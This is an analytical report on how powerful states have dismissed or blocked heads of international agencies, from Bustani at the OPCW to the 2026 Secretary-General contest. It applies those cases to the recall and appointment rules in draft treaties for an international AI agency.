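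If an inquiry has cleared the head but the largest contributor still refuses to fund the agency under that head, the members have to choose between the money and the principle. Bustani told them that surrendering the OPCW to one member would be "capitulation", not compromise. He also warned that his departure would not end the shortage. By his account, the OPCW needed an increase of more than 20 per cent for 2003, and the major contributors had already refused to accept more than 10 per cent. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but if his figures were right, part of the shortage came from the members' unwillingness to pay more, and a new Director-General would face it too.

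How much members should give up to keep a head independent depends on what the agency does. Tavadian finds that independence means different things in different organisations, which may be reasonable. A secretariat that mainly arranges meetings might lose little if members could dismiss its head at will. The OPCW's staff inspect the same governments that would judge the Director-General, so the case for secure tenure is much stronger there.

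### Can an employment court settle the question?

The Tribunal could settle Bustani's claim against the OPCW, but it was poorly placed to settle the wider question. Its jurisdiction covered his terms of employment, so only the dismissed head could sue. Brazil could not, although it had argued that the dismissal harmed the whole organisation. If Bustani had accepted a payment instead of suing, no court would have examined the Conference's decision.

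The OPCW shares this weakness with international organisations generally. Dunworth (2008) treats the dismissal as a problem of organisations' lack of accountability and proposes legal measures to make them more accountable.

The International Court of Justice would be a more natural place than an employment court to decide what the Conference may do. Under Article XIV of the Convention, the Conference or the Council can ask it for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. The opinion could deal openly with the head's constitutional role, but it would not be binding, and governments that had just voted to dismiss a head would have little reason to ask for one. An employment court may be second best, but a dismissed head can bring a case there without those governments' permission.

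### Do damages without reinstatement deter anyone?

Bustani's award was too small to do much to deter member states from dismissing another head. The judges based most of it on lost pay, so a dismissal costs less the longer a head has served, and would cost very little in the last year of a term.

Reinstatement would be a stronger threat, at least in theory. The judges set the dismissal aside, and Bustani might have asked for his post back. But the Tribunal's statute lets it award compensation instead when cancelling a decision is impossible or unwise, and by July 2003 the OPCW had another Director-General. If Bustani had returned, he would have depended for his budget on the governments that had voted him out.

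Damages still do some good, because a head who expects to receive the rest of his pay has less to fear personally from refusing an improper request. They protect the official more than the office, since the government that wanted him gone still gets a new head.

The ruling may also influence governments that are unsure how to vote. The states that abstained in 2002 had only the Legal Adviser's opinion to counter the American view of the law. A hesitant government could now cite the ruling to justify voting against dismissal, even to an ally.

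The OPCW's later history is consistent with this but does not prove it. The starting dates in the OPCW's 2009, 2017 and 2025 appointment decisions imply that Pfirter, Ahmet Üzümcü and Fernando Arias each served the full eight years that the Convention allows. The judgment may have discouraged attempts to remove them, but it is also possible that no powerful member wanted to remove them, or that they had learned from Bustani's example not to quarrel with the largest contributor.

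## How else do powerful states push out or block agency heads?

Bustani's case is unusual because the United States removed him in the middle of a term. In the best-documented comparable cases, it waited until the official's term was nearly over and then opposed giving them another. It did this to the UN Secretary-General in 1996, the chair of the UN's climate panel in 2002 and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2005, and failed only at the IAEA. Other powerful states have tried the same thing, most recently Russia in July 2026.

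### Boutros Boutros-Ghali and the veto

The UN General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. In 1996, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat, was nearing the end of his first five-year term as Secretary-General. According to a chronology by Global Policy Forum, US Secretary of State Warren Christopher telephoned the New York Times on 19 June and said, as an anonymous source, that the United States would not support a second term. The newspaper reported the next day that the United States would use its veto if necessary. Boutros-Ghali replied that he would stand anyway.

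The United States had first tried to arrange a quieter exit. Cheng (1996) reported in *US demands its way on UN secretary-general* that the United States had offered Boutros-Ghali a face-saving one-year extension, which he refused. Christopher said he had worked for a "dignified and appropriate withdrawal".

Ten of the Council's 15 members, including China, France and Russia, sponsored a resolution to give Boutros-Ghali a second term. The UN Security Council (1996) voted by secret ballot at a private meeting on 19 November and recorded 14 votes in favour and one against. The vote against was a veto, so the resolution failed. The official communiqué did not name the country that cast it, but the United States later acknowledged its vote, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site. The United Nations (1997) reported that the Assembly appointed Kofi Annan of Ghana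 on 17 December.

Senior American officials said that only a new Secretary-General would persuade the Republican-controlled Congress to pay the $1.5 billion the United States owed the UN, according to Deseret News' *U.S. vetoes a second term for U.N. secretary-general* (1996). Because the United States had a veto, the administration only had to get other governments to give up on Boutros-Ghali afterwards, not frighten them into voting with it. They gave up on him within a month of the veto.

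Deseret News reported that the United States had offended many key allies when it announced its opposition in June. African governments had insisted that their continent deserved two terms in the post. Annan's appointment met that demand, which probably made the veto easier to accept.

The Soviet Union used the veto in this way before the United States did. On 13 March 1953 it vetoed a resolution on appointing a Secretary-General, and it too acknowledged the veto only later. That veto blocked a candidate rather than ending an incumbent's tenure.

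### Robert Watson and the missing nomination

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, had chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, since 1996. He lost the post on 19 April 2002, three days before the OPCW dismissed Bustani. Unlike Bustani, he did not depend on the post for his living, because he was also the World Bank's chief scientist.

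The Bush administration refused to renominate Watson, which Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) described as effectively ending his chances. According to Mail & Guardian's *Don't like the message?* (2002), American officials said in early April that they were backing India's candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, and one added that the administration was "unhappy with Watson". Lewis (2002) reported that only India had nominated anyone by the 15 March deadline, although the IPCC's secretariat was likely to accept later nominations. Watson still stood, but Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49, with each country having one vote.

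A year earlier, in February 2001, the oil company ExxonMobil had asked the White House in a memo, "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and released it with *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002). The memo proves that ExxonMobil wanted Watson out, but not that the administration acted for that reason. An official quoted by CBS News said that developing countries had put forward a very strong candidate for the first time and that it was time to give them a chance.

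That explanation may be partly true, because developing countries had their own reasons to elect an Indian, but there are also reports of lobbying. All Our Yesterdays' *April 19, 2002* (2022) quotes the Guardian, which cited diplomats who described a behind-the-scenes American campaign to turn developing countries against Watson. The NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002) said that industry lobbyists had worked with oil-exporting states to collect votes, and that the IPCC had always chosen its chair by consensus until then. The diplomats were anonymous and the NRDC was campaigning against the administration, so it is hard to know how many of the 76 votes the lobbying produced.

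Watson was more vulnerable than Bustani because the government that wanted Watson replaced would normally have nominated him. Bustani's own government, by contrast, had refused to recall him.

### Why did ElBaradei survive?

Mohamed ElBaradei's case is the closest to Bustani's. ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat, had led the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, since 1997. Before the Iraq war, he had contradicted American claims about Iraq's nuclear capabilities. Nuclear Engineering International named John Bolton as the main force behind the attempt to deny him a third term.

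The United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), saying that heads of UN agencies should serve only two. UN diplomats said Washington opposed him because it thought he was soft on Iraq and Iran, according to Reuters' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) unanimously approves third term for Mohamed ElBaradei* (2005). JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005) reported that the United States itself cited his positions on both countries when it formally opposed him in April. The United States had earlier refused Boutros-Ghali a second term, which a two-term limit would have allowed.

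The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors appoints the agency's head, with the approval of its full membership. By custom, a candidate who wins less than two-thirds of the Board stands aside. The United States therefore needed 11 other Board members to block ElBaradei, according to the Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*. It apparently found none. The Board put off its decision from April to June to avoid a confrontation, and in early June the United States gave up. The Board chose ElBaradei by consensus on 13 June 2005. The full membership approved him on 26 September for a term running to the end of November 2009, according to the IAEA's *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General* (2005).

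The voting rules do not explain why he survived and Bustani did not, because the United States needed fewer allies at the IAEA than the 16 that had voted for its no-confidence motion in the OPCW's Council.

The lack of a rival is a better explanation. The Australian foreign minister, Alexander Downer, publicly ruled himself out, and two Japanese diplomats also appear to have declined. The IAEA's questions about Brazil's and South Korea's nuclear programmes hurt possible candidates from those countries. Pomper wrote in *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* that nobody would step forward once France, Germany and some developing countries had made their support for ElBaradei clear. OPCW members, by contrast, could dismiss Bustani without having a successor ready.

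But ElBaradei's support was part of the reason he had no rival. Germany had voted to dismiss Bustani, and France had abstained. In 2005 both were negotiating with Iran, together with Britain, and the United States was relying on their diplomacy, according to RFE/RL. Nuclear Engineering International reported a view that changing the IAEA's leadership during the Iranian crisis could be a mistake. The Iraq war had also made it harder to hold ElBaradei's doubts about Iraqi weapons against him, because the weapons were not found. The vote on Bustani took place before the war could prove him right in the same way.

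Money may also have mattered. The United States paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, and the Arms Control Association mentioned this as possible leverage. Accounts of the 2005 campaign do not describe an ultimatum like the one reported at the OPCW. No one can know whether the Board would have stayed united against such an ultimatum.

ElBaradei had visited the United States before the decision, and a journalist asked him afterwards whether he had made a deal. In the interview, published by the IAEA, he said that the United States was joining the consensus because the overwhelming majority of the Board supported him. He had an interest in giving that answer, but it fits the United States' failure to find 11 allies. The most likely explanation is that the United States needed European help over Iran more than it needed a new head of the IAEA.

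### Attempts in 2026

On 24 July 2026 the UN General Assembly voted on a second term for Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed four more years. Türk had criticised Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and had called for investigations into deaths in American immigration custody. Brunnstrom (2026) reported for Reuters in *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning* that Russia, Israel and the United States all opposed him.

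The opponents first tried to delay a full-term appointment. The United States moved to postpone the decision and lost by 27 votes to 63, with 47 abstentions. Russia then proposed to extend Türk's appointment for only 81 days, to the end of 2026, when Guterres was due to leave. That proposal lost by 19 votes to 71, with 52 abstentions. The Assembly then approved the full term by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*.

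Russia argued that the next Secretary-General should be free to choose. The argument was reasonable, and Peru gave a similar reason for abstaining. It also suited Russia, which can veto any candidate for Secretary-General. A short extension would have moved the decision from the outgoing Secretary-General to a successor who had just needed the consent of both Russia and the United States.

The American representative warned that his government would "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding" if the Assembly approved Türk. The Assembly approved him anyway, with China and the European Union among those voting in favour. One reason may be that the United States had already cut its funding and left dozens of UN bodies, so other governments had less to gain by giving way. The United States also has no veto in the Assembly. CIVICUS Lens' *A divided vote for the UN's human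 rights chief* nevertheless pointed to the 26 states that did not take part in the vote and to the office's dependence on governments for money. Türk's opponents can still cut his budget.

The contest to succeed Guterres shows how much more power a few states have to block a candidate when they hold a veto. In October, the Council held its first straw poll with red ballots to distinguish the permanent members' votes. *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all three leading candidates drew two red "discourage" votes. One of them was Rafael Grossi, who followed ElBaradei's successor as head of the IAEA. *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by the tenth poll, on 30 November, three permanent members were discouraging Grossi. With less than a month of Guterres's term left, the Council had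 still not agreed on anyone.

The ballots are secret, so nobody can say whether Grossi lost those votes because of his inspections. But an agency head who hopes for a higher post has a reason to avoid offending the five permanent members, even if his present job is secure.

### What political scientists have measured

These cases are well known because they caused public quarrels, so they cannot show how often agency heads lose their posts under pressure. Researchers have collected a lot of data on who the heads are, but much less on why they leave.

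The largest dataset covers 2,030 heads of 400 organisations between 1966 and 2019. Lee, Jackson and Lipscy (2025) built it to study the under-representation of women in *Glass Ceilings, Glass Walls, and Glass Cliffs*. Heads served for about 5.4 years on average, if each of its 10,918 observations is one organisation in one year. Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Executive Heads in International Organizations*, counted 128 heads at 18 organisations from 1980 to 2015. That is about 4.5 years each, based on the founding dates they list for the secretariats. Both averages are rough and probably a little low, because they leave out any years a head served before or after the period studied.

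Averages like these do not show how many heads left early. A head who completes a four-year term counts the same as one whom the members force out four years into an eight-year tenure. Some data even exclude the most relevant cases. *Does the appointment of secretaries-general to lead global bureaucracies correlate* traces the nationalities of the heads of 37 global organisations from 1945 to 2016, using 1,888 yearly observations, but leaves out anyone who served for less than a year.

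There is better evidence on whether power helps a country to place its own nationals. *Mediating power?*, a study of 69 organisations between 1970 and 2017, found that powerful countries win more headships where the members choose by majority vote. Even when each country has one vote, a powerful government can do more than others to assemble a majority, as the United States did against Bustani. The study found less consistent evidence that powerful countries win more headships where the organisation's staff have more authority.

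The best study of who stays in office covers the leaders of UN peacekeeping missions, whom the Secretary-General appoints and replaces. *Politics or Performance?* (Lundgren, Oksamytna and Bove, 2022) followed 149 military commanders and 89 civilian heads in 38 missions between 1978 and 2017. The median commander stayed for 21 months and the median civilian head for 25. The study estimated each leader's chance of leaving in a given month, allowing for the mission's record on violence and attacks, the leader's experience and other factors.

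Commanders from the Security Council's five permanent members stayed about 13 months longer than others at the same level of performance, and their estimated risk of leaving in any month was about 65 per cent lower. Performance mattered much less, as a commander whose mission did well could expect to stay about 26 months, compared with 23 for one whose mission did badly. For civilian heads, whose job is closer to Bustani's, neither performance nor a permanent member's backing had a clear effect. Coming from a richer country did not protect either group, and commanders from richer countries left sooner.

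The researchers warn that these results don't prove causation. Few commanders come from the permanent members. The study tests whether powerful states protect their own nationals, not whether they push out those of other countries. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether an agency head who angers a major funder leaves sooner.

Lundgren and colleagues report that most underperforming mission leaders leave quietly, when the UN lets their contracts lapse or suggests that they leave early. The researchers knew of only two public dismissals, in 2015 and 2016. After the UN dismissed the Kenyan commander of its South Sudan mission in 2016, Kenya withdrew its troops from the mission. The mission's civilian head also left during the same crisis, but the UN presented her departure as voluntary and planned.

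### Is non-renewal a cheaper form of dismissal?

The main methods differ in how many other governments have to cooperate and in what a head can do about them afterwards:

| Method | Whose agreement it takes | Cost to the state | Visibility | Legal remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal (Bustani) | Two-thirds of the members voting yes or no | A campaign across the membership and a share of any compensation | High | A claim for the rest of the term's pay |
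| Non-renewal by vote (Watson, ElBaradei) | Enough members to elect a rival or block the incumbent | Finding a rival and votes | Medium | Weak, since the term has ended |
| Veto (Boutros-Ghali) | Nobody else's | Anger among allies and a possible vacancy | High if announced | Practically none |
| Pressure to resign (Bustani and Boutros-Ghali, both of whom refused) | The head's | Low | Low if it works | Weak, since the head agreed to go |

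Non-renewal certainly carries less legal risk than removing a head mid-term. The Tribunal protected Bustani's right to finish his term, but no head has a right to another one. A head who was not renewed could perhaps argue that a government had applied improper pressure, but even a successful claim would probably bring little money, because there would be no unfinished term to compensate.

Blocking a head's reappointment can also take far fewer votes than removing him. Opponents need a majority to pass a motion of removal, but a head who wants another term needs a majority to support him. If Bustani had been seeking renewal in March 2002, he would have needed 28 votes in the Executive Council. The 17 members who backed the motion of no confidence were too few to pass it, but they could have denied him another term, since he could have won at most 24 votes without them. They would not have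 had to prove or even state a charge.

The United States could not use non-renewal against Bustani in 2002, because he was already in his last term and it wanted him out within weeks. When a state wants an agency head out quickly, or the head cannot stand again, its only remaining options are dismissal and pressure to resign.

Efforts to deny an agency head another term can also fail, as they did with ElBaradei, even where dismissal might succeed, because governments are reluctant to drop an incumbent without an alternative. A state with a veto does not have to win votes to block an incumbent, but a successor must still be found, and the deadlock over Guterres's replacement shows how long agreeing on one can take.

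A head who wants a second term may avoid offending powerful governments even if none of them makes a threat. This may be the most common form of pressure and the hardest to measure, because no vote or court case would record it. Successful pressure to resign is almost as hard to detect. If Bustani had accepted the offer to leave quietly in February 2002, there would have been no roll call or legal judgment, and the public might have known only that he had left.

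## What do proposals for an international AI agency say about its head?

Proposals for an international AI agency concentrate on what it would control, and few describe who would run it. Two draft treaties contain rules for a Director-General, and both would let a governing council recall the head without giving a reason or holding a hearing. The drafts differ in how many governments would have to agree, which could have changed the outcome in Bustani's case.

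### A council of two

One of the drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft in fifteen articles with commentary. It would ban anyone from training an AI system with more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) computing operations. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the agency would restrain some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China.

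Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections. The Coalition Technical Body, whose work resembles that of the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, tracks AI chips, checks what their owners use them for and monitors training. There is no equivalent of the OPCW's Conference, but other signatories can attend a review conference every three years, and the Council may invite some of them to its discussions.

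The technical body has a Director-General, whose job description and term of four years, renewable once, closely follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. Unlike the Convention, the draft has the Council alone make the appointment. It also adds a rule on removal, the lack of which caused so much argument in 2002: "The Executive Council can recall the Director-General." Article III lists no grounds for recall and doesn't provide for notice, a hearing, an appeal or an acting replacement. It also omits the Convention's ban on the head taking instructions from governments and the matching duty of governments not to influence the head.

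The number of votes needed to recall the head is not quite certain. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, without defining the word, and lets each member veto the technical body's decisions alone. The natural reading is that the Council can act only if both members agree, though either can stop something alone. Recalling the head is an action, so both would have to agree. MIRI's description of the Council as governing by "unanimous consensus" supports this reading. There is only a weak argument that one member could recall the head alone because recall is a form of oversight, like the veto. The veto covers the technical body's decisions, whereas the head's appointment is a decision of the Council itself.

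### Would Bustani have survived?

If recall needs consensus, Bustani would probably have kept his post. The United States would have proposed his recall, and China, which voted against removing him in both March and April 2002, would have objected. The Americans could not then have turned to a larger meeting, as they did when they lost in the OPCW's Council. None of the 47 other governments that voted for his dismissal would have had a vote.

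But his survival would have depended entirely on China. Consensus usually means that nobody objects, and Article III does not cover abstentions, so the recall might have passed if China had abstained, as 43 states did in April 2002. The United States would also have had only one government to persuade, and could have offered it something in return.

If a single member can recall the head, the draft protects the head far less than the OPCW's treaty did. Under such a rule, the United States could have dismissed Bustani in January 2002 without approaching Brazil, pressing him to resign or collecting votes.

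On either reading, the two powers together could dismiss a head at any time and for any reason. This is a serious weakness in an agency whose main task is to watch those two countries. Both might want to remove a Director-General who found that they were training forbidden systems, or who wanted stricter limits than either would accept. At the OPCW, two governments that wanted to remove the head would still have needed the votes of other members.

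The recall clause would also make it harder for a dismissed head to win in court. The judges who ruled for Bustani in 2003 relied on general principles and on the purpose of a fixed term, and the Convention contained no power of dismissal that the OPCW could cite. If a treaty expressly allowed recall, the head would have to argue that the same principles limit that power. A tribunal might accept this argument, but it would have to go further than the judges did in Bustani's case.

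Requiring consensus to remove a Director-General protects bad ones as well as good ones. If a Director-General secretly worked for China, the United States could not remove him without China's agreement. It could complain under the draft's dispute procedure, but the Council also decides disputes. It could also block the technical body's work or leave the treaty. Leaving takes twelve months' notice and means giving up its large clusters of AI chips. A dispute over one official could therefore threaten the whole agreement.

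Withholding contributions would be a stronger threat than it was in 2002. The United States was responsible for about 22 per cent of the OPCW's contributions and had already paid half of its share for 2002 when it reportedly threatened to withhold the rest. Under this draft, only Council members pay assessed contributions, on a scale they set themselves. If the United States and China paid equal shares, either could withhold half the regular budget, and a head might resign before anyone proposed a recall.

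### One vote against a second term

The consensus rule protects the head only until the first term ends. The Council also decides on reappointment, so either power could refuse it without giving a reason. A government that wanted to block a second term needed 13 allies in the OPCW's Council and 11 on the IAEA's Board, but under the consensus rule it would need none. Like Boutros-Ghali, a Director-General could lose a second term to a single veto, so one who hoped to stay would have to keep two rival governments content for four years.

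The two governments might also deadlock over a successor, as the UN Security Council has over the next Secretary-General. Article III does not provide for an acting head, although it gives the Director-General personally the power to tighten the rules in an emergency.

Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council. If the consensus rule stayed in place, each new member could block both the recall of a serving Director-General and the appointment of a new one, so enlargement would make both harder.

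### What a veto leaves for the head to decide

Under this draft, a powerful government would seldom need to remove the head, because it could veto the technical body's decisions. Several American complaints about Bustani concerned things he did without the members' approval, such as his approach to Iraq. The United States could have stopped him from doing these things if it had held such a veto.

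Even without the veto, the draft leaves the head much less to decide than Bustani had:

- Training runs that use between a hundredth of the banned amount and the full amount need written approval from inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", either of whom may refuse. These inspectors act for their governments, whereas Bustani's were international civil servants.
- A short-notice inspection needs consensus in the Council, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory.
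- The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments without filtering it. Bustani had to judge when a doubt about a member's compliance was serious enough to report. The new head would have no such choice with these two.

Two significant powers remain. If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, so a government that dislikes one can usually wait. (Article III does not address whether the head could issue the same change again on the thirty-first day.)

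The Director-General's other power is over publication. The technical body tests new AI models, and it may give detailed information to member states or the public if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A Council member could veto a disclosure only before it was made. A government that feared an embarrassing disclosure about its own companies would therefore have a good reason to want the Director-General removed first. It would need its rival's consent, however, and the rival might want the information disclosed.

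Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for this structure. The first is speed, because the technical body can act quickly and the agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments must approve changes. The second is that no agreement would work without the United States and China, which will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. Scher and colleagues also value consensus because it makes the limits on AI harder to relax under short-term pressure. They do not explain the recall clause, so the protection that consensus gives the head may be accidental.

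The argument about consent is sound up to a point, since neither government is likely to let a foreign official halt its companies' work unless it can stop him. But the veto already lets them do that, and it is hard to see why they would also need the power to dismiss him without stating a reason.

The draft also relies less on an honest head than the Convention does, because the United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to check compliance. A smaller country without such services would still depend on the Director-General's reports, but would have no vote on whether he stayed.

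### A council of fifteen

A second draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Much of its text matches the MIRI draft, but its institutions follow the OPCW's. An International Superintelligence Agency would have a Conference of all members, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. Five of the Council's 15 seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the Conference would elect the other ten to represent the world's regions.

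Again the Director-General serves four years, renewable once, and the Council can recall him without stating grounds or holding a hearing. Appointment and recall each require a two-thirds majority of the Council, and no member has a veto. The proposed agency's Conference, unlike the OPCW's, has no part in either decision. That would at least make it harder for a government that lost in the Council to try again in the Conference, as the United States did in 2002.

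The draft does not specify what the two-thirds is a share of, and that question decided both votes on Bustani in 2002. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, the United States and Britain voted for removal in April 2002, China and Russia voted against, and France abstained. If the Council's ten elected members had divided in the same proportions as the other states in the roll call, the Council would have cast about seven votes for removal and two or three against, with the rest abstaining. Bustani would have stayed if removal required two-thirds of all 15 members, which is ten votes, but would have been removed if only yes and no votes counted.

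Regional seats might have brought in more of the Latin American, African and Arab states that abstained, and fewer Europeans. That would not necessarily have helped Bustani under the second counting rule. If only China and Russia had voted against dismissing him, four votes in favour would have been enough, however many states abstained.

The ambiguity is probably an oversight. For the Secretariat's emergency changes, the treaty text counts members "present and voting", while the commentary refers to a simple majority of Council members, which is a different rule. The writers also admit in the commentary that they are "not well-versed in international law", and they offer the text only as an illustration.

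The Director-General would have more power here than under the MIRI draft. A simple majority of the Council could keep an emergency change in force over American or Chinese objections. The agency's own staff, not national inspectors, would review training runs below the prohibited level. They would normally keep what they learned confidential and inform the members only after finding a violation. The Director-General would therefore face a decision much like Bustani's over unresolved inspections, and a government under suspicion would have more to gain from replacing the Director-General.

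If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies warns in its commentary that governments may not trust the agency to stay independent of its most powerful members. As an alternative, it mentions a narrower agreement between the United States and China that would require each country to give up less autonomy. It does not link the concern about independence to the head's tenure.

The two drafts compare with the OPCW's rules as follows:

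| | OPCW in 2002 | MIRI draft | Fifteen-member draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Council | Council |
| Written power to dismiss | None | Yes, no grounds required | Yes, no grounds required |
| Votes used or needed to dismiss | Two-thirds of members voting yes or no | Probably both Council members | Two-thirds of the Council, counting rule unclear |
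| Members needed to block a second term | 14 of 41 | 1 of 2 | 6 of 15, if all members count |
| Can one state veto technical decisions? | No | Yes | No |
| Bustani's fate | Dismissed | Stays if China objects | Depends on how abstentions count |

### Proposals that leave the head out

The treaty drafted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) provides for a powerful agency but does not mention its head. It bans training above the same limit as the MIRI draft and commits states to negotiate the agency later. The agency could adjust the limit, or lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Few international officials have ever held so large a power. Leaving the agency to later talks makes a first agreement easier, but states would then negotiate the head's post after accepting limits that the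 head could help to change.

Miotti also noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had supported the idea of an AI organisation similar to the IAEA. Readers can infer little about the head of an "IAEA-style" agency unless the proposal also adopts the IAEA's rules of appointment. Even under those rules, ElBaradei would have lost his post in 2005 if the United States had found enough allies on the Board.

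In *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years, the campaign group ControlAI proposes new international institutions meant to keep controls on AI from collapsing under "geopolitical rivalries". Its executive summary does not discuss who would lead these institutions, although a contest over their leadership is one of the likelier forms such a rivalry would take.

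*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead proposes an international network of AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If national institutes held this power jointly, there might be no single head for a powerful state to remove. The pressure would move to the institutes' directors, whose own governments could presumably replace them. In 2002 Brazil could tell the United States that it had no say over Bustani's future, but a government asked to replace the director of its own institute could not give that answer.

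None of these drafts is close to adoption. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, has said that binding global rules are essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Tech Policy Press, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*). In February 2026 the UN appointed a scientific panel on AI, which Guterres called a "foundational step" towards global understanding of the technology (Desmarais 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). The panel assesses research, so it resembles the climate panel that Robert Watson chaired more than it resembles the OPCW.

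Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist. They outline a path that starts with joint American and Chinese declarations and secure channels between officials, with a full agreement coming later. The early steps would not require a Director-General, so governments would have time to rewrite the recall clause before anyone held the post.

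## How should the head of an AI agency be chosen, and for how long?

In most international agencies, a small council proposes one person as head, and a larger assembly of members makes or approves the appointment. The rules differ mainly in how many governments it takes to stop a candidate.

### Who can block a candidate?

At the OPCW, 14 of the Executive Council's 41 members can block a candidate, and the Conference cannot substitute its own. The Convention has no procedure for a deadlock, so the Council would have to keep trying, with the same candidates or new ones.

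*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference of all members elects the other 22. The head of the agency needs the support of two-thirds of the Board, so 12 votes against are enough to reject a candidate. The 13 advanced countries could block anyone if they ever acted together.

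The IAEA's Board deadlocked in March 2009, when neither of the two candidates to succeed ElBaradei won the required two-thirds of the vote, and it reopened nominations. Yukiya Amano of Japan won in July by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. Had the abstaining member voted against him, he would have fallen short, because 23 is less than two-thirds of 35.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 copies the OPCW's rule. Its Executive Council would recommend a Director-General and its Conference would make the appointment, for four years, renewable once. Eighteen of the Council's 51 members could block a recommendation. But the treaty is not in force, because it still needs ratification by the United States, China and several other states. In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission of all the signatories appoints an Executive Secretary, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.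 An AI treaty might also wait years for ratification, and its signatories could use the same arrangement to start an agency.

A candidate for UN Secretary-General needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto. Candidates publish a statement of their aims and disclose how they fund their campaigns, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. They also answer questions in public.

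The decision itself is much less open. In straw polls, each Council member marks every candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". The National (2026) reported that the Council kept no official record of the first poll in 2026 and destroyed the ballots. Most UN members wanted the Assembly to hold polls of its own, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *UN Security Council conducts first straw poll*, but the Assembly left the idea out of its 2025 resolution on the process. The UN Charter has no rule for a deadlock either, as Massoud (2026) noted in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*

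| Post | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can block a proposal | Written rule for a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Director-General | Executive Council | Conference | 14 of 41 members | None |
| IAEA Director General | Board of Governors | General Conference | 12 of 35 members | The Board reopened nominations in 2009 |
| Head under the test-ban treaty (not in force) | Executive Council | Conference | 18 of 51 members | None |
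| UN Secretary-General | Security Council | General Assembly | Any permanent member, or 7 of 15 members | None |

The International Organization for Migration (IOM) has a rule for long contests. Its members vote until a candidate has two-thirds of the votes, and if they reach a fourth ballot, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out (IOM, 2023). This narrows the field but can't guarantee a winner, because the last two candidates may split the votes 60 to 40.

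### How the OPCW chose Sabrina Dallafior Matter

Fernando Arias's second term was due to end in July 2026, and the OPCW began the search for his successor sixteen months earlier. In March 2025 the Council approved a timetable, the OPCW's *Road Map for the Process of the Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025), which gave governments until 16 May to nominate candidates. Governments nominated eleven candidates, four from Africa, four from Eastern Europe, two from Latin America and one, the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior Matter, from Western Europe. No permanent member of the Security Council nominated anyone.

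Each regional group met the candidates in early June. On 7 July, each candidate had 35 minutes to address the Council and answer five questions, one from each group. The OPCW's *Report on the Current Status of the Process of the Appointment* (2025) shows that the Secretariat planned to send the candidates the questions the Friday before, to give them all an equal chance. This was fair, but it tested how well they could prepare more than what they already knew.

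The Council then held ten straw polls between 15 September and 9 October. According to the OPCW (2025), Ghana's candidate withdrew after the first poll, and the candidates from Romania, Hungary, Botswana, Costa Rica and Tunisia had withdrawn by 19 September, the day of the third. Ecuador's candidate withdrew on 1 October. The candidates from Nigeria, Estonia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina withdrew on 7, 8 and 9 October respectively, which left only Dallafior Matter. The Council's report gives the dates of the polls but not the votes.

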